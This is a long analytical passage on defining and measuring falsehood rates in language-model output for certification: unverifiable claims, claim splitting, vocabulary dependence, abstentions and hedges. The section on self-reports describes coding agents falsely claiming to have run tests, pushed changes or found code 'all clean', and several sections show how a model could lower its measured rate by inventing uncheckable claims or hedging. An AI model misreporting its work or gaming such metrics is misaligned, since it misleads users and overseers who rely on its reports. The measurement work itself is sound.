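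If a model states that torture is wrong, a realist auditor would presumably score the claim as true, an error theorist would score it as false, and an expressivist would leave it out of the count. Evidence about the model would not settle this disagreement. A certifier can avoid it by excluding normative statements and saying so in the certificate. A realist can accept this, because excluding a statement doesn't imply that it is neither true nor false.

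To stay neutral, the certifier has to remove these statements from both the numerator and the denominator. Otherwise, a model could improve its score by adding opinions. For example, if the auditor kept the two opinions in response C and scored them as "not false", the pooled claim rate would fall from 7.5% to 3/42, or 7.1%, and the response-average rate would fall from 11.25% to 8.4%. The response-average rate falls more because C is short and has a high error rate, so two extra statements lower its rate considerably.

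The main objection to excluding moral and political statements is that a model could tell users that slavery was justified and still pass. That is true, and it is a good reason to test models for such statements separately. But including them would require the certifier to publish a list of correct moral and political views, which many of the people who are supposed to trust the certificate would reject.

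Exclusion also leaves some political decisions to make, because some words both describe and condemn. "The strike was a war crime" passes judgement and applies a legal definition. A workable rule is to count such a statement only when the response relies on the definition, for example by citing a treaty. Certifiers should publish their rulings on the common cases ("terrorist", "corrupt", "genocide"), since critics will look there first for bias.

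### Three rules for statements nobody can check

Let m be the number of checkable claims, f the number of those that are false, and u the number of unverifiable claims. In the example audit, m = 40, f = 3 and u = 3. The auditor can exclude the unverifiable claims, label them false, or report them as a separate rate. The table also includes counting them as not false, as some evaluators do.

| Treatment of unverifiable claims | Formula | Example audit |
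|---|---|---|
| Exclude them | f / m | 3/40 = 7.5% |
| Label them false | (f + u) / (m + u) | 6/43 = 14.0% |
| Count them as not false | f / (m + u) | 3/43 = 7.0% |
| Report them separately | f / m and u / (m + u) | 7.5% false, 7.0% unverifiable |

The any-falsehood rate is 50% in every case, because response B already contains a false claim. If the three unverifiable statements had been in D, labelling them false would have raised the rate to 75%.

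Evaluators use all of these rules, and some mix them. Song and colleagues' VeriScore excludes statements that are uncheckable by nature, such as opinions and advice. If a claim looks checkable but the search results don't settle it, VeriScore labels it "unsupported", as it does claims that the evidence contradicts. It therefore applies the exclusion rule to the first group and something close to the "label them false" rule to the second. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses VeriScore as its main measure, with GPT-5 as the checker.

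*GameCommBench* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) labels unverifiable claims false. It tested AI commentary on chess, Go, soccer, basketball and the video game *League of Legends*, and checked background remarks about players and teams against a prepared knowledge base. If the checker finds no valid evidence there, the claim is "labeled false by construction". Six models scored 68% on average. The score doesn't show how much of the remaining 32% was real mistakes and how much was true remarks that the knowledge base didn't cover.

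*NewsBench* (2026), which evaluates AI answers about the news, has the opposite default. Its raters mark a claim false only when evidence clearly contradicts it and mark everything else true, including ambiguous cases. *Nomad* (2026) uses an intermediate rule for AI-written research reports, giving a quarter of a point to a claim whose cited source the checker can't retrieve. Under that rule, the example audit's result would be 12.2%.

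The choice of how to count undecided claims can matter far more than it does in the example audit. Song and colleagues had people judge 320 claims from language models against up to ten search results each. The evidence supported 176 claims, contradicted 9 and left 135 undecided. The falsehood rate for this sample is 4.9% if the undecided claims are excluded, 45% if they count as false and 2.8% if they count as not false. When the researchers looked further into 15 of the undecided claims, they confirmed one, found weak evidence against another, judged two too vague to check and could not settle the other eleven. Today's search agents might settle more of them than was possible in 2024, when the study was done.

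Excluding uncheckable claims rewards a model for inventing them. A checker can catch a made-up court case but not a made-up private conversation. If the model in the example had replaced its three false claims with uncheckable ones, its rate would have been 0/37, or zero, but its users would have been no better informed. Counting uncheckable claims as not false is worse, because each invention then lowers the rate. Ten more would lower the rate in the example from 3/43 (7.0%) to 3/53 (5.7%).

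Labelling unverifiable claims false removes this incentive but penalizes true statements that are hard to check, such as a correct statement about a village's history or about a book that exists only on paper. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) points out that current evaluations have this flaw, because they give a true claim without retrieved support the same label as a false one. Developers would have a reason to train models to stick to well-documented subjects, which would hurt people who ask about a small place or a rare disease. The figure would also mislead buyers. Someone who reads "14% false" will assume that the auditor found 14% of claims to be false, when the auditor found 7%.

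This rule still has some merit. Evans and colleagues' standard covers statements that are unacceptably likely to be false, and a precise, confident claim that nobody can trace to a source often fits that description. The model could have output "I don't know" instead. But an auditor may fail to find a source that exists, for example if the model learned the fact from a book that no search engine covers.

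Reporting a separate rate for unverifiable claims seems the best of the three options. It has a precedent in fact-checking research, where the test sets in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) have separate labels for claims with too little evidence and for claims with conflicting evidence. It also lets readers work out the range of possible falsehood rates. In the example, 7.0% of the 43 claims are false if all three unverifiable claims are true, and 14.0% are false if all three are false. Excluding the unverifiable claims gives 7.5%, which is correct for all 43 only if unverifiable claims are false as often as checkable ones. That assumption is generous, because the model may have invented the claims that can't be verified.

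A certificate should limit both the falsehood rate and the unverifiable rate. If the model replaced its three false claims with uncheckable ones, its falsehood rate would fall to zero, but its unverifiable rate would double from 7.0% to 14.0% and exceed the second limit. However, models are harder to rank by two rates than by one.

### What a model reports about its own actions

Statements that can't be checked with a search engine but are easy to check against the right record are claims of fact and belong in the count. For example, when a coding agent (a model that writes and runs software) reports "I ran the tests", a log of its commands will show whether it did.

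Rules written for chatbots can miss claims a model makes about its own actions. Metropolitansky and Larson told annotators that a sentence about the model's inability to answer, such as one reporting that the search results contained nothing relevant, is not a factual claim. That rule makes sense for checking facts about the world, but in an audit it would leave out a false report of an unsuccessful search by a model that never searched.

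*MCAIR* (2026) defines a false completion report using two binary variables. The first is 1 if the log supports that the agent completed the task, and the second is 1 if the final report claims or strongly implies completion. The report is false when the first is 0 and the second is 1. *MCAIR* treats this as a mismatch between report and log, not as evidence that the agent meant to deceive, and a falsehood rate requires only the mismatch.

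These falsehoods are also hard to excuse. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the records that contradict such a claim are already in the agent's context, the text available to it as it writes. Under a negligence standard, the agent should nearly always have been able to get the claim right.

We can often check an agent's statements about its actions quickly against its log. In a case from *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026), an agent reported "All tests pass", but its log showed that it had only read files and searched their text, and had never started a test. Another agent reported pushing its changes to a remote server, but its log contained no push command.

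Statements are harder to classify when the agent did something real and then overstated the result. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that ran a linter, a program that looks for faults in code, and filtered the output to a line stating that it had checked 236 files and applied no fixes. The agent reported "All clean." The line showed that the check had finished, but not that the code was free of errors. An auditor should assess the action and the outcome separately. The agent did run the linter, but the log does not support "all clean." If the auditor can rerun the linter, the claim about the code can be marked true or false. Otherwise, it is unverifiable.

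The auditor also needs a log that the agent can't alter. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that independently records every command in files that the agent can read but not change. These records show what the agent did but not why. If an agent writes, "I chose this library because it is faster," the auditor can test the library's speed but can't verify that speed was the agent's reason for choosing it.

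*Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), a study of user accounts of agents going wrong, found that 679 accounts (10.3%) involved an agent misreporting its own actions. This percentage is a share of complaints, so it doesn't measure how often agents' reports of their own actions are false.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) covers two relevant tests. The first checks for misleading statements in the model's final message after a coding task, including false reports of completed actions, tool access, verification or ongoing background work. At maximum reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol made such statements four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI chose the tasks to provoke dishonesty and left out the standard instructions its products use to discourage it, so neither model's rate describes ordinary use.

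In the second test, the model gets a task that would normally need a search, but the search tool is unavailable. The model fails if its final message doesn't acknowledge this. OpenAI first put GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate at ten times GPT-6 Astra's. An appendix added later that month gives 77.8% for Sol and 1.6% for Astra, a ratio of nearly fifty. OpenAI had slightly updated the test in the meantime, which may explain the difference.

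An auditor can't count the 77.8% directly toward a falsehood rate. A model that answers from memory and never mentions searching has left out something the user would want to know, but it may not have stated anything false. The response contains a false claim about the model's actions only if it states or clearly implies that the model searched, for example with "I checked the latest figures".

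## Dividing a response into claims

The example audit starts from fifty separate statements, but a language model writes paragraphs. Someone has to divide the text into claims before counting them, and how they divide it affects the falsehood rate even when everyone agrees about what is true.

### One sentence, several counts

Suppose a user asks who Marie Curie was, and the response includes this sentence: "She and Pierre, her devoted husband, discovered polonium and radium in Paris in 1897." The year is wrong, because the Curies discovered both elements in 1898, but the other facts are right.

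An extractor (the person or program that turns text into claims) works through the sentence in five steps.

1. Select the factual content. "Devoted" is a judgement, so it goes.
2. Resolve pronouns and ambiguity. "She" is Marie Curie. "In 1897" could apply to both discoveries or only to radium, but most readers would apply it to both.
3. Split the sentence into claims.
4. Restore missing context. A fact-checker can't do anything with "it happened in 1897", so the extractor writes out who discovered what.
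5. Remove duplicates. If the split produced both "Pierre was Marie's husband" and "Marie was Pierre's wife", one of them goes.

The third step has no single correct result:

| Claims | What the extractor separates | False claims | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The marriage; the discovery of both elements in Paris in 1897 | 1 | 50% |
| 4 | The marriage; the discovery of both elements; its place; its year | 1 | 25% |
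| 7 | The marriage; then, for each element, the discovery, its place and its year | 2 | 29% |

The rate falls to 25% when the extractor separates the wrong year from the correct details around it. It rises again with seven claims because the year appears once for each element, so the single error counts twice. An extractor that split the sentence only by element would get three claims, two of them false, for a rate of 67%. Finer splitting can therefore raise or lower the rate.

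In the example audit, suppose a finer extractor split each of the 40 plain claims in two and each error ended up in only one half. The pooled claim rate would drop from 7.5% to 3/80, or 3.75%, and the response-average rate from 11.25% to 5.6%. The any-falsehood rate would stay at 50%, because splitting claims doesn't change whether a response contains a falsehood. This is another reason to prefer the any-falsehood rate as the headline figure, though it requires an extractor that leaves nothing out.

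### From FActScore to Claimify

Most current methods descend from FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues introduced in 2023 to score biographies written by language models. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. FActScore divides a passage into sentences and prompts a language model, with a few worked examples, to break each sentence into "independent facts". A checker then compares each fact with a source such as Wikipedia, and the score is the percentage of facts that the source supports. *FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) still uses this kind of unit, splitting the text in one step and replacing pronouns with names in another.

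Wanner and colleagues tested how much the choice of splitter matters by running different splitters on the same biographies, 500 from each of 12 language models. The coarsest splitter produced an average of 20.0 claims per biography that the original sentences supported, and the finest produced 42.3. The FActScore also changed with the splitter, and the finest splitter gave a lower score than most of the others.

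They designed that splitter themselves, basing it on Bertrand Russell's logical atomism, which holds that the simplest facts are properties of one thing or relations between things. They argue that the best split gives the best estimate of a text's accuracy, and they favour splits with many claims that the text actually makes.

Metropolitansky and Larson doubt that "as fine as possible" means anything definite. "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" divides naturally into two claims, one for each state, but an extractor could go on to extract "California has implemented a ban" and then "California exists". Wanner and colleagues avoid the last claim only because they decided not to treat existence as a property. This is a sensible convention, but a certifier who wants the finest possible split will need several more like it.

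Metropolitansky and Larson therefore do not test how finely Claimify, their extraction method, divides a text. They test three other properties, the first of which is whether each claim follows from the text.

The second criterion is whether the claims cover all the checkable content and nothing else. A language model breaks the source sentence into elements and labels each one checkable or not. "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes" has three elements: the flag is iconic, it has 50 stars, and it has 13 stripes. Only the last two are checkable. An extractor that returns "the flag is iconic" and "the flag has numerous stars and stripes" has found claims in the sentence but missed both numbers.

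The third is whether a claim has lost context that would change the verdict. Their example is "John Smith supports government regulations", taken from a sentence about a podcast on electric vehicles. A fact-checker might find that Smith opposes AI regulation and mark the claim false, although the original sentence was accurate. To detect such cases, the researchers have a language model rewrite the claim with all the available context, then search for evidence on both versions and compare the verdicts.

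They ran Claimify and three earlier methods on the same 6,490 sentences:

| Method | Claims extracted | Claims that follow from the text | Coverage score (out of 100) | Claims that pass the context test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 12,533 | 99.0% | 83.7 | 80.5% |
| VeriScore | 7,475 | 99.2% | 62.5 | 79.3% |
| SAFE | 24,185 | 96.6% | 57.3 | 78.7% |
| DnD | 29,036 | 89.1% | 56.2 | 78.6% |

The number of claims varies almost fourfold between methods. Much of this variation arises because SAFE and DnD have no instructions to skip sentences without facts. But the methods also split sentences differently. In sentences where they found claims, VeriScore averaged 2.85 claims per sentence and DnD averaged 4.64.

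Claimify is clearly the best of the four on coverage but only slightly ahead on context. Even with Claimify, adding the missing context changed the verdict on about 12% of claims. Between 6.5% and 7.5% went from supported to unsupported, depending on the search engine, and 5% went from unsupported to supported. Adding context therefore raised the share of unsupported claims by 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points, so missing context alone could determine whether a model passes a 2% limit. Some of these changes may reflect different search results rather than the added context.

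Claimify also has a step for sentences with several readings. "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that AI advanced both fields at both companies, or that it advanced renewable energy at A and sustainable agriculture at B. If the surrounding text mentions that A builds solar panels and B reduces farms' water use, most readers would choose the second reading, and Claimify rewrites the sentence accordingly. It resolves an ambiguity only if a group of readers would probably agree on the reading. Claimify runs this step three times and keeps the sentence only if at least two runs classify it as clear or resolve the ambiguity. Otherwise it discards the whole sentence, including any clear parts.

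Discarding ambiguous sentences makes sense for a tool that should never misquote its source, but an audit needs a stricter rule. The auditor could keep what all the readings share and count a claim as false if it is false on every reading. For example, the year in the Curie sentence is wrong whether it applies to one element or both.

### How much the split varies

The same extractor can produce different claims from the same text. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, a reproduction study from October 2026, two scoring runs produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the responses. The differences were probably small. Most of the lists had around 25 claims, and if each claim had an independent 3% chance of differing, fewer than half of such lists would match. The result shows that an auditor can't treat the list as fixed, but it doesn't show that the falsehood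 rate varies widely between runs.

In the same study, two of the researchers independently labelled 300 extracted claims, and both judged 24 of them (8%) not to be claims at all. Rerunning won't fix this problem. The researchers had balanced the sample between supported and unsupported claims, so the share in ordinary output may be different.

Different extractors disagree much more. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of a short text stating that France is in Europe and that, as of 2026, it has 64.5 million people, excluding its overseas departments. VeriScore extracts two claims from this text, while RefChecker, which writes every claim as a subject, a relation and an object, extracts four. If the year were wrong, the falsehood rate would be 50% with VeriScore and 25% with RefChecker.

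RefChecker doesn't always divide text more finely than VeriScore. On 200 long answers about subjects such as psychology and virology, RefChecker extracted 5,198 claims and VeriScore extracted 10,686. On biographies, the totals were close, at 3,253 and 3,567 respectively. The gap seems to depend on the material, so an auditor can't correct for the choice of extractor with a fixed conversion factor. In *Peerify* (2026), a paper on claims in peer reviews, three extractors measured against the same reference list returned 739, 923 and 2,464 claims.

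People and programs split text into claims differently. *Factcheck-Bench* (2023) compared human splits with ChatGPT's, and the number of claims differed for 66 of 277 sentences. ChatGPT produced more claims in 48 of those cases.

*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. Two of the researchers checked 410 extracted claims by hand and found one that misstated the response and only three missing claims. This shows that the extractor was faithful to the text, but another faithful extractor could still have returned a different number of claims, as with the lists of two, four and seven claims about the Curies, which are all faithful.

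One might hope to settle the matter by choosing the size of claim that fact-checkers judge most accurately. The results are mixed:

- *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that checkers tend to accept a multipart claim when the evidence supports only part of it, which favours splitting.
- In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting helped when each part came with its own evidence. When every part came with the evidence for the whole claim, it made little difference or did harm.
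- *MiniCheck* (2024) found no consistent gain from splitting, at two to four times the cost.
- Liu and colleagues found that checking short claims whole was slightly more accurate than any of the splitting methods they tried, at least when the checker already had the right evidence.

According to *The Warrant Gap* (2026), neither the largest nor the smallest possible claims are ideal, because the smallest lose the context that gives them meaning. Accuracy can rule out claims that are far too large or too small, but it leaves a wide range of sizes in between.

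Comparison with human scores doesn't settle how to divide a response either. Liu and colleagues score the core of a claim and each qualifier (such as a date) separately, which brings their results closer to human scores than scoring whole claims does. But the human scores were themselves percentages of small facts, which favors methods that also count small facts.

### The count also depends on the vocabulary

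Philosophers of science found a deeper problem in the 1970s while trying to define truthlikeness, or how close a false theory comes to the truth. They wanted a definition because many past theories were false, but some were better than others. One approach was to count the basic facts that a theory gets wrong, but David Miller argued that this count depends on the language used to state the theory.

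The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a version of Miller's argument about the weather. Suppose the day is in fact hot, rainy and windy. Now introduce two new words. A day is "Minnesotan" if it is both hot and rainy or neither, and "Arizonan" if it is both hot and windy or neither. The actual day is therefore hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan. Three forecasts all get the heat wrong:

| Forecast | In ordinary words | Errors | In the new words | Errors |
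|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | not hot, rainy, windy | 1 | not hot, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 3 |
| B | not hot, not rainy, windy | 2 | not hot, Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 2 |
| C | not hot, not rainy, not windy | 3 | not hot, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 1 |

Forecast A predicts rain and wind without heat, so the day it describes is neither Minnesotan nor Arizonan. Forecast C predicts no heat, rain or wind, so the day it describes is both Minnesotan and Arizonan. Switching to the new vocabulary therefore raises A's falsehood rate from 33% to 100% and lowers C's from 100% to 33%. Every forecast makes three claims in both vocabularies, so a rule about how finely to split a response won't prevent this change.

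Logic alone can't rule out the new words, even though they look artificial. Someone who grew up with "hot", "Minnesotan" and "Arizonan" could define a rainy day as one that is either both hot and Minnesotan or neither, and "rainy" would look artificial to them.

The same reversal can happen with ordinary words. Suppose two models describe a company's year, in millions:

| | Revenue | Costs | Profit |
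|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Model X | 110 | 80 | 30 |
| Model Y | 110 | 70 | 40 |

If the models report revenue and costs, X makes two errors and Y makes one. If they report revenue and profit, X makes one and Y makes two. Either pair determines the third figure, so each model's output contains the same information in both cases. If they report all three figures, each makes two errors.

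Some philosophers reply to Miller that only some properties are real divisions in nature, so that "rainy" counts and "Minnesotan" doesn't. Science would then have to discover which properties are genuine. This view is respectable in metaphysics, but it gives an auditor little help with costs and profit, because neither is more plausibly a division in nature than the other.

Pavel Tichý denied that the two vocabularies express the same propositions. A is close to the truth in the ordinary words, where they differ in one respect, but in the new words they differ in every respect. Tichý held that how close a possibility is to others is part of what makes it the possibility it is, so the apparent translations aren't really translations. This removes Miller's contradiction, but it has the serious drawback that two groups of forecasters could respond to the same weather with what look like equivalent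 forecasts, and one group would be close to the truth while the other was far from it.

In *Truthlikeness, Translation, and Approximate Causal Explanation*, Barnes looks for a measure of progress that stays the same under translation, based on how close a theory comes to getting the causes right. Such a measure would be hard to apply to a list of dates and addresses.

The most useful reply for a certifier is to accept this dependence on vocabulary and fix the vocabulary by convention. In *Conceptual Dependence of Verisimilitude (Against Miller's Translation Invariance Demand)*, Raclavský rejects the demand that closeness to truth be unchanged by translation. On his view, a theory is close to the truth only relative to a chosen set of basic concepts, and each of Miller's two rankings is correct relative to its own set.

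The vocabulary used to count claims can change which of two models has the lower falsehood rate, whereas switching from miles to kilometres never changes which of two roads is longer. A certifier who chose the vocabulary after seeing the results could choose the winner, so the vocabulary has to be fixed beforehand. The obvious convention is to count claims in the words the model used, because the user reads those words and may act on them. To compare two models on the same facts, the certifier can also ask both for the same figures.

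Miller's argument doesn't affect the any-falsehood rate. A forecast that is entirely true in one vocabulary is entirely true in the other, so A, B and C each contain a falsehood in both vocabularies. But this rate can't distinguish A from C.

### What a certificate has to freeze

*Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) describes the way to split and check claims as "always underspecified". A certificate that reports a claim rate needs at least four things specified before the audit starts.

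The first is the extractor, including the language model inside it. When Metropolitansky and Larson replaced GPT-4o with Mistral Large, the share of VeriScore's claims that followed from the text fell from 99.2% to 80.2%, and Claimify's coverage score fell from 83.7 to 74.9. A certifier should preferably use a model whose weights it can keep, because a company can change or retire a hosted model. It should also save the lists of claims so that another auditor can rescore them without repeating the extraction.

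The prompt and its worked examples come next. Wanner and colleagues found that the examples seemed to affect the split more than the wording of the instruction. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses a prompt that instructs the extractor to copy claims exactly, even implausible ones. Without such an instruction, an extractor might correct 1897 to 1898, and the error would not be counted.

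The same prompt sets a maximum of ten claims per response. In the example audit, this would cut response B from 20 plain claims to ten and response D from 13 to ten, leaving 27 in total. If B's one false claim were kept, the pooled claim rate would be 3/27, or 11.1%. If it were dropped, the rate would be 2/27, or 7.4%, and the any-falsehood rate would fall from 50% to 25%. A cap may be reasonable in a research tool that has to limit costs, but an audit should not use one.

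The granularity rule should specify where splitting stops. One workable rule gives each stated name, number, date, place or relation its own claim, and keeps a qualifier attached if removing it could change the verdict. For example, "excluding overseas departments" would stay with the population of France. A detail that applies to several things, such as the year in the Curie sentence, would count once, so that sentence would have four claims and a rate of 25%. The prompt in *The Warrant Gap* adds a good safeguard by requiring the claims to include every detail of the original and add nothing to it.

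Finally, the duplicate rule has to cover repetition by both the extractor and the model. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a sentence says that Ronaldo won two trophies while playing for Corinthians. Their extractor attaches the club to each trophy, which turns three pieces of information into four units unless they merge the repeats. Without merging, the average gap between their scores and human scores grew only slightly, from 8.2 to 8.5 percentage points with their main model.

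Repetition by the model can matter more. If response D ended with a summary restating its 13 true claims, counting them again would lower the pooled claim rate from 7.5% to 3/53, or 5.7%. It seems best to count each claim, true or false, once per response, and to count it again in any other response where it appears, because a false one may mislead someone else there.

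## Scoring abstentions and hedged statements

Besides a list of claims, the definition needs rules for scoring cases where a model declines to answer or puts "probably" in front of a claim. Both can help users when the model is likely to be wrong, so the scoring shouldn't penalize them. But if the scoring is too lenient, a model can lower its falsehood rate just by being vague.

### What to divide by when a model declines to answer

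OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two older models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions that each have one right answer. The top three rows of the table are OpenAI's figures, and the rest are calculated from them.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 26% | 75% |
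| Wrong, as a share of questions attempted | 26/48 = 54% | 75/99 = 76% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 26/78 = 33% | 75/76 = 99% |

By accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly ahead, although it gave almost three times as many wrong answers. OpenAI argues that accuracy-only tests encourage guessing. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point, but it gets nothing if it abstains. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the research paper behind the announcement, reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

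The newer model does better on all three error rates, but its lead ranges from 22 to 65 percentage points. Dividing the number of false answers by all questions gives the chance that someone who asks a question gets a false answer. Dividing by attempts gives the chance that a given answer is false. Dividing by the questions not answered correctly shows how often the model gives a wrong answer when it lacks the right one, which measures its tendency to bluff.

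Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, uses the bluffing measure in its AA-Omniscience benchmark and calls it the hallucination rate. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which has 6,000 questions on 42 topics. A language model grades each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For a question about the energy content of coal coke, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. The hallucination rate is the number of incorrect answers divided by the total number graded incorrect, partially correct or not attempted.

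The choice of denominator can reverse a ranking. The table compares four models from 2025 on the same questions. The figures for wrong answers are calculated from published scores, and the "attempted" column excludes partially correct answers.

| Model | Right | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of those attempted | Wrong, of those not right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 58% | 26% |
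| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 50% | 64% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 56% | 81% |

Haiku has the lowest error rate by two measures and the highest by the third. It abstained often, but when it answered, it was wrong more often than right.

To see which measure suits a certificate, suppose gpt-5-thinking-mini had abstained more often on SimpleQA:

| Change | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of those attempted | Wrong, of those not right |
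|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 54% | 33% |
| Abstains on 10% more of the questions, all of which it would have got wrong | 16% | 42% | 21% |
| Abstains on 10% more of the questions, all of which it would have got right | 26% | 68% | 30% |
| Abstains on a random half of its attempts | 13% | 54% | 15% |

Withholding right answers improves the bluffing measure. Abstaining at random improves both that measure and the share of all questions answered wrongly. The error rate among attempts improves only if the model abstains on questions it was more likely than usual to get wrong, which is when users would want it to abstain.

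The bluffing measure also becomes harder to interpret as models improve. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest overall score on the current version of Artificial Analysis' benchmark, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, and gets 79% of questions right. Its scores imply that about 12% of its answers are wrong, which is roughly 57% of the questions it doesn't get right. A buyer who took 57% for the chance of a false answer would greatly overestimate the risk. The third-lowest hallucination rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. This is plausible because, as OpenAI points out, a small model that knows no Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, while a model that knows some has to work out how confident to be.

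A certificate should report the error rate among attempted questions alongside the share of questions on which the model abstained. Without the second figure, a model could pass by answering a few easy questions and refusing the rest.

The example audit contains no abstentions. A fifth response that consisted only of "I don't know" would contain no claims about the world. It would affect the rates just as a poem would, so the auditor should leave it out too.

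Some apparent abstentions contain claims. "I don't know why the mayor resigned in 2019" gives no reason, but it presupposes that the mayor resigned that year. If the mayor didn't, the response contains a falsehood. A model can also abstain on one part of a question and answer the others. The simplest rule is to count a response as an abstention only if the extractor finds no claims of fact in it.

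The definition should also specify what the auditor tells the model about abstaining. Jackson and colleagues instruct models to answer only if they are confident, and add that abstaining is better than being wrong. This is reasonable for testing whether a model can recognise the limits of its knowledge, but most users never give such an instruction, so a rate measured with it would probably understate how often they receive false answers.

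### Net scores

AA-Omniscience also combines right and wrong answers into a net score:

net score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

An abstention or a partially correct answer adds nothing to the numerator. The score runs from −100 to 100, and 0 means as many right answers as wrong ones. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini would get −4 and o4-mini −51. This score is much closer to what users care about than accuracy alone, because a wrong guess lowers it.

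Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that, oddly, a model that never answered would have scored 0 and placed fourth out of the 36 models they tested. They argue that no real model came close to this, since even the most cautious one attempted 42% of the questions. The leading score is now 67, far above the 0 a model would get for never answering.

A net score can't replace a falsehood rate, because it can hide an increase in false answers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 had a net score of 0.57, where 1 is perfect, on the public AA-Omniscience questions without web search. This was slightly below the score of its predecessor, Mythos 5, and within the margin of error. But Mythos 5.1 abstained less often and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones.

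Models with the same net score can also have very different falsehood rates. A model could score 0.57 by answering 57% of questions correctly and abstaining on the rest, stating no falsehoods. It could also score 0.57 by answering every question, with 78.5% right and 21.5% wrong. Anthropic publishes the shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions alongside the net score, so readers can calculate whichever rate they need.

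### Confidence targets

The net score gives right and wrong answers equal and opposite weight. This may be fair for a pub quiz but is much too lenient for questions about drug doses. Kalai and colleagues propose a general rule in which the tester sets a confidence target, t, which is how sure a model should be before it answers. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points.

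Let p be the probability that the model's answer is right, and let k be the penalty for a wrong one. Answering earns p − (1 − p)k points on average, and abstaining earns none, so answering scores higher on average when p is greater than k/(1 + k). Setting this threshold equal to t gives a penalty of k = t/(1 − t).

| Confidence target | Penalty for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 50% | 1 |
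| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 98% | 49 |

Kalai and colleagues list a penalty of 2 for the 75% target, but their formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a target of 67%.

A target of 0% gives ordinary accuracy scoring, where a guess never lowers the score. A target of 50% gives the AA-Omniscience net score. On the SimpleQA results, o4-mini scores higher than gpt-5-thinking-mini only if the target is below about 4%. With a target of 50% or more, both models score lower than a model that never answers.

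Scoring old results like this is a little unfair, because a model can't adjust to a penalty that isn't in its instructions. Kalai and colleagues want the target written into each question. Candidates for some exams with negative marking, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, were likewise told how many points they would lose for a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues concede that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm a wrong answer does, which depends on the problem, the application and the users, but they argue that even a fairly arbitrary target allows objective grading if it is stated. If the target is hidden, a cautious model and a bold one can each be the best choice for some penalty, and no model is best overall unless it is always correct.

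A certificate that limits falsehoods to 2% on average does not require a 98% confidence target, with its penalty of 49, for each answer. If a model answers only at 98% confidence or higher, and its confidence is accurate, its error rate will usually be well below 2%, because its confidence in many answers will be close to 100%. It could answer some questions at 90% confidence and still meet the limit. The 98% target would suit a certificate that guaranteed something about each answer, which is much stronger than a limit on the average.

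### Four simple rules for a hedge

Response D of the example audit has four hedged statements, such as "the bridge probably opened in 1931", and two of them have false content. The auditor could ignore the hedges and score the content, count each false statement as half an error, leave hedged statements out, or count them as claims but never as errors.

| Rule | Pooled claim rate | Response-average rate | Any-falsehood rate |
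|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the hedge | 5/44 = 11.4% | 14.2% | 75% |
| Half an error for false content | 4/44 = 9.1% | 12.7% | Needs a further rule |
| Exclude hedged statements | 3/40 = 7.5% | 11.25% | 50% |
| Never an error | 3/44 = 6.8% | 11.25% | 50% |

The any-falsehood rate changes most, because D had no other errors. Partial blame works with this rate only if somebody decides whether half an error makes a response faulty.

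Ignoring hedges is the easiest rule to apply, and it protects readers who skip over the word "probably". But if the bridge opened in 1932, the rule penalizes "the bridge opened in 1931" and "the bridge probably opened in 1931" equally, even though only the second includes a warning. Developers would then have no reason to train a model to express doubt. The rule also gives absurd results for weak hedges, since it would count "It may rain in Leeds tomorrow" as a falsehood if the day turned out dry.

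Excluding hedged statements is too lenient, for the same reason as excluding unverifiable ones. If the example model had put "probably" in front of its three false plain claims, its rate would have been zero. Treating hedged statements as never false is even more lenient, because it also adds them to the denominator.

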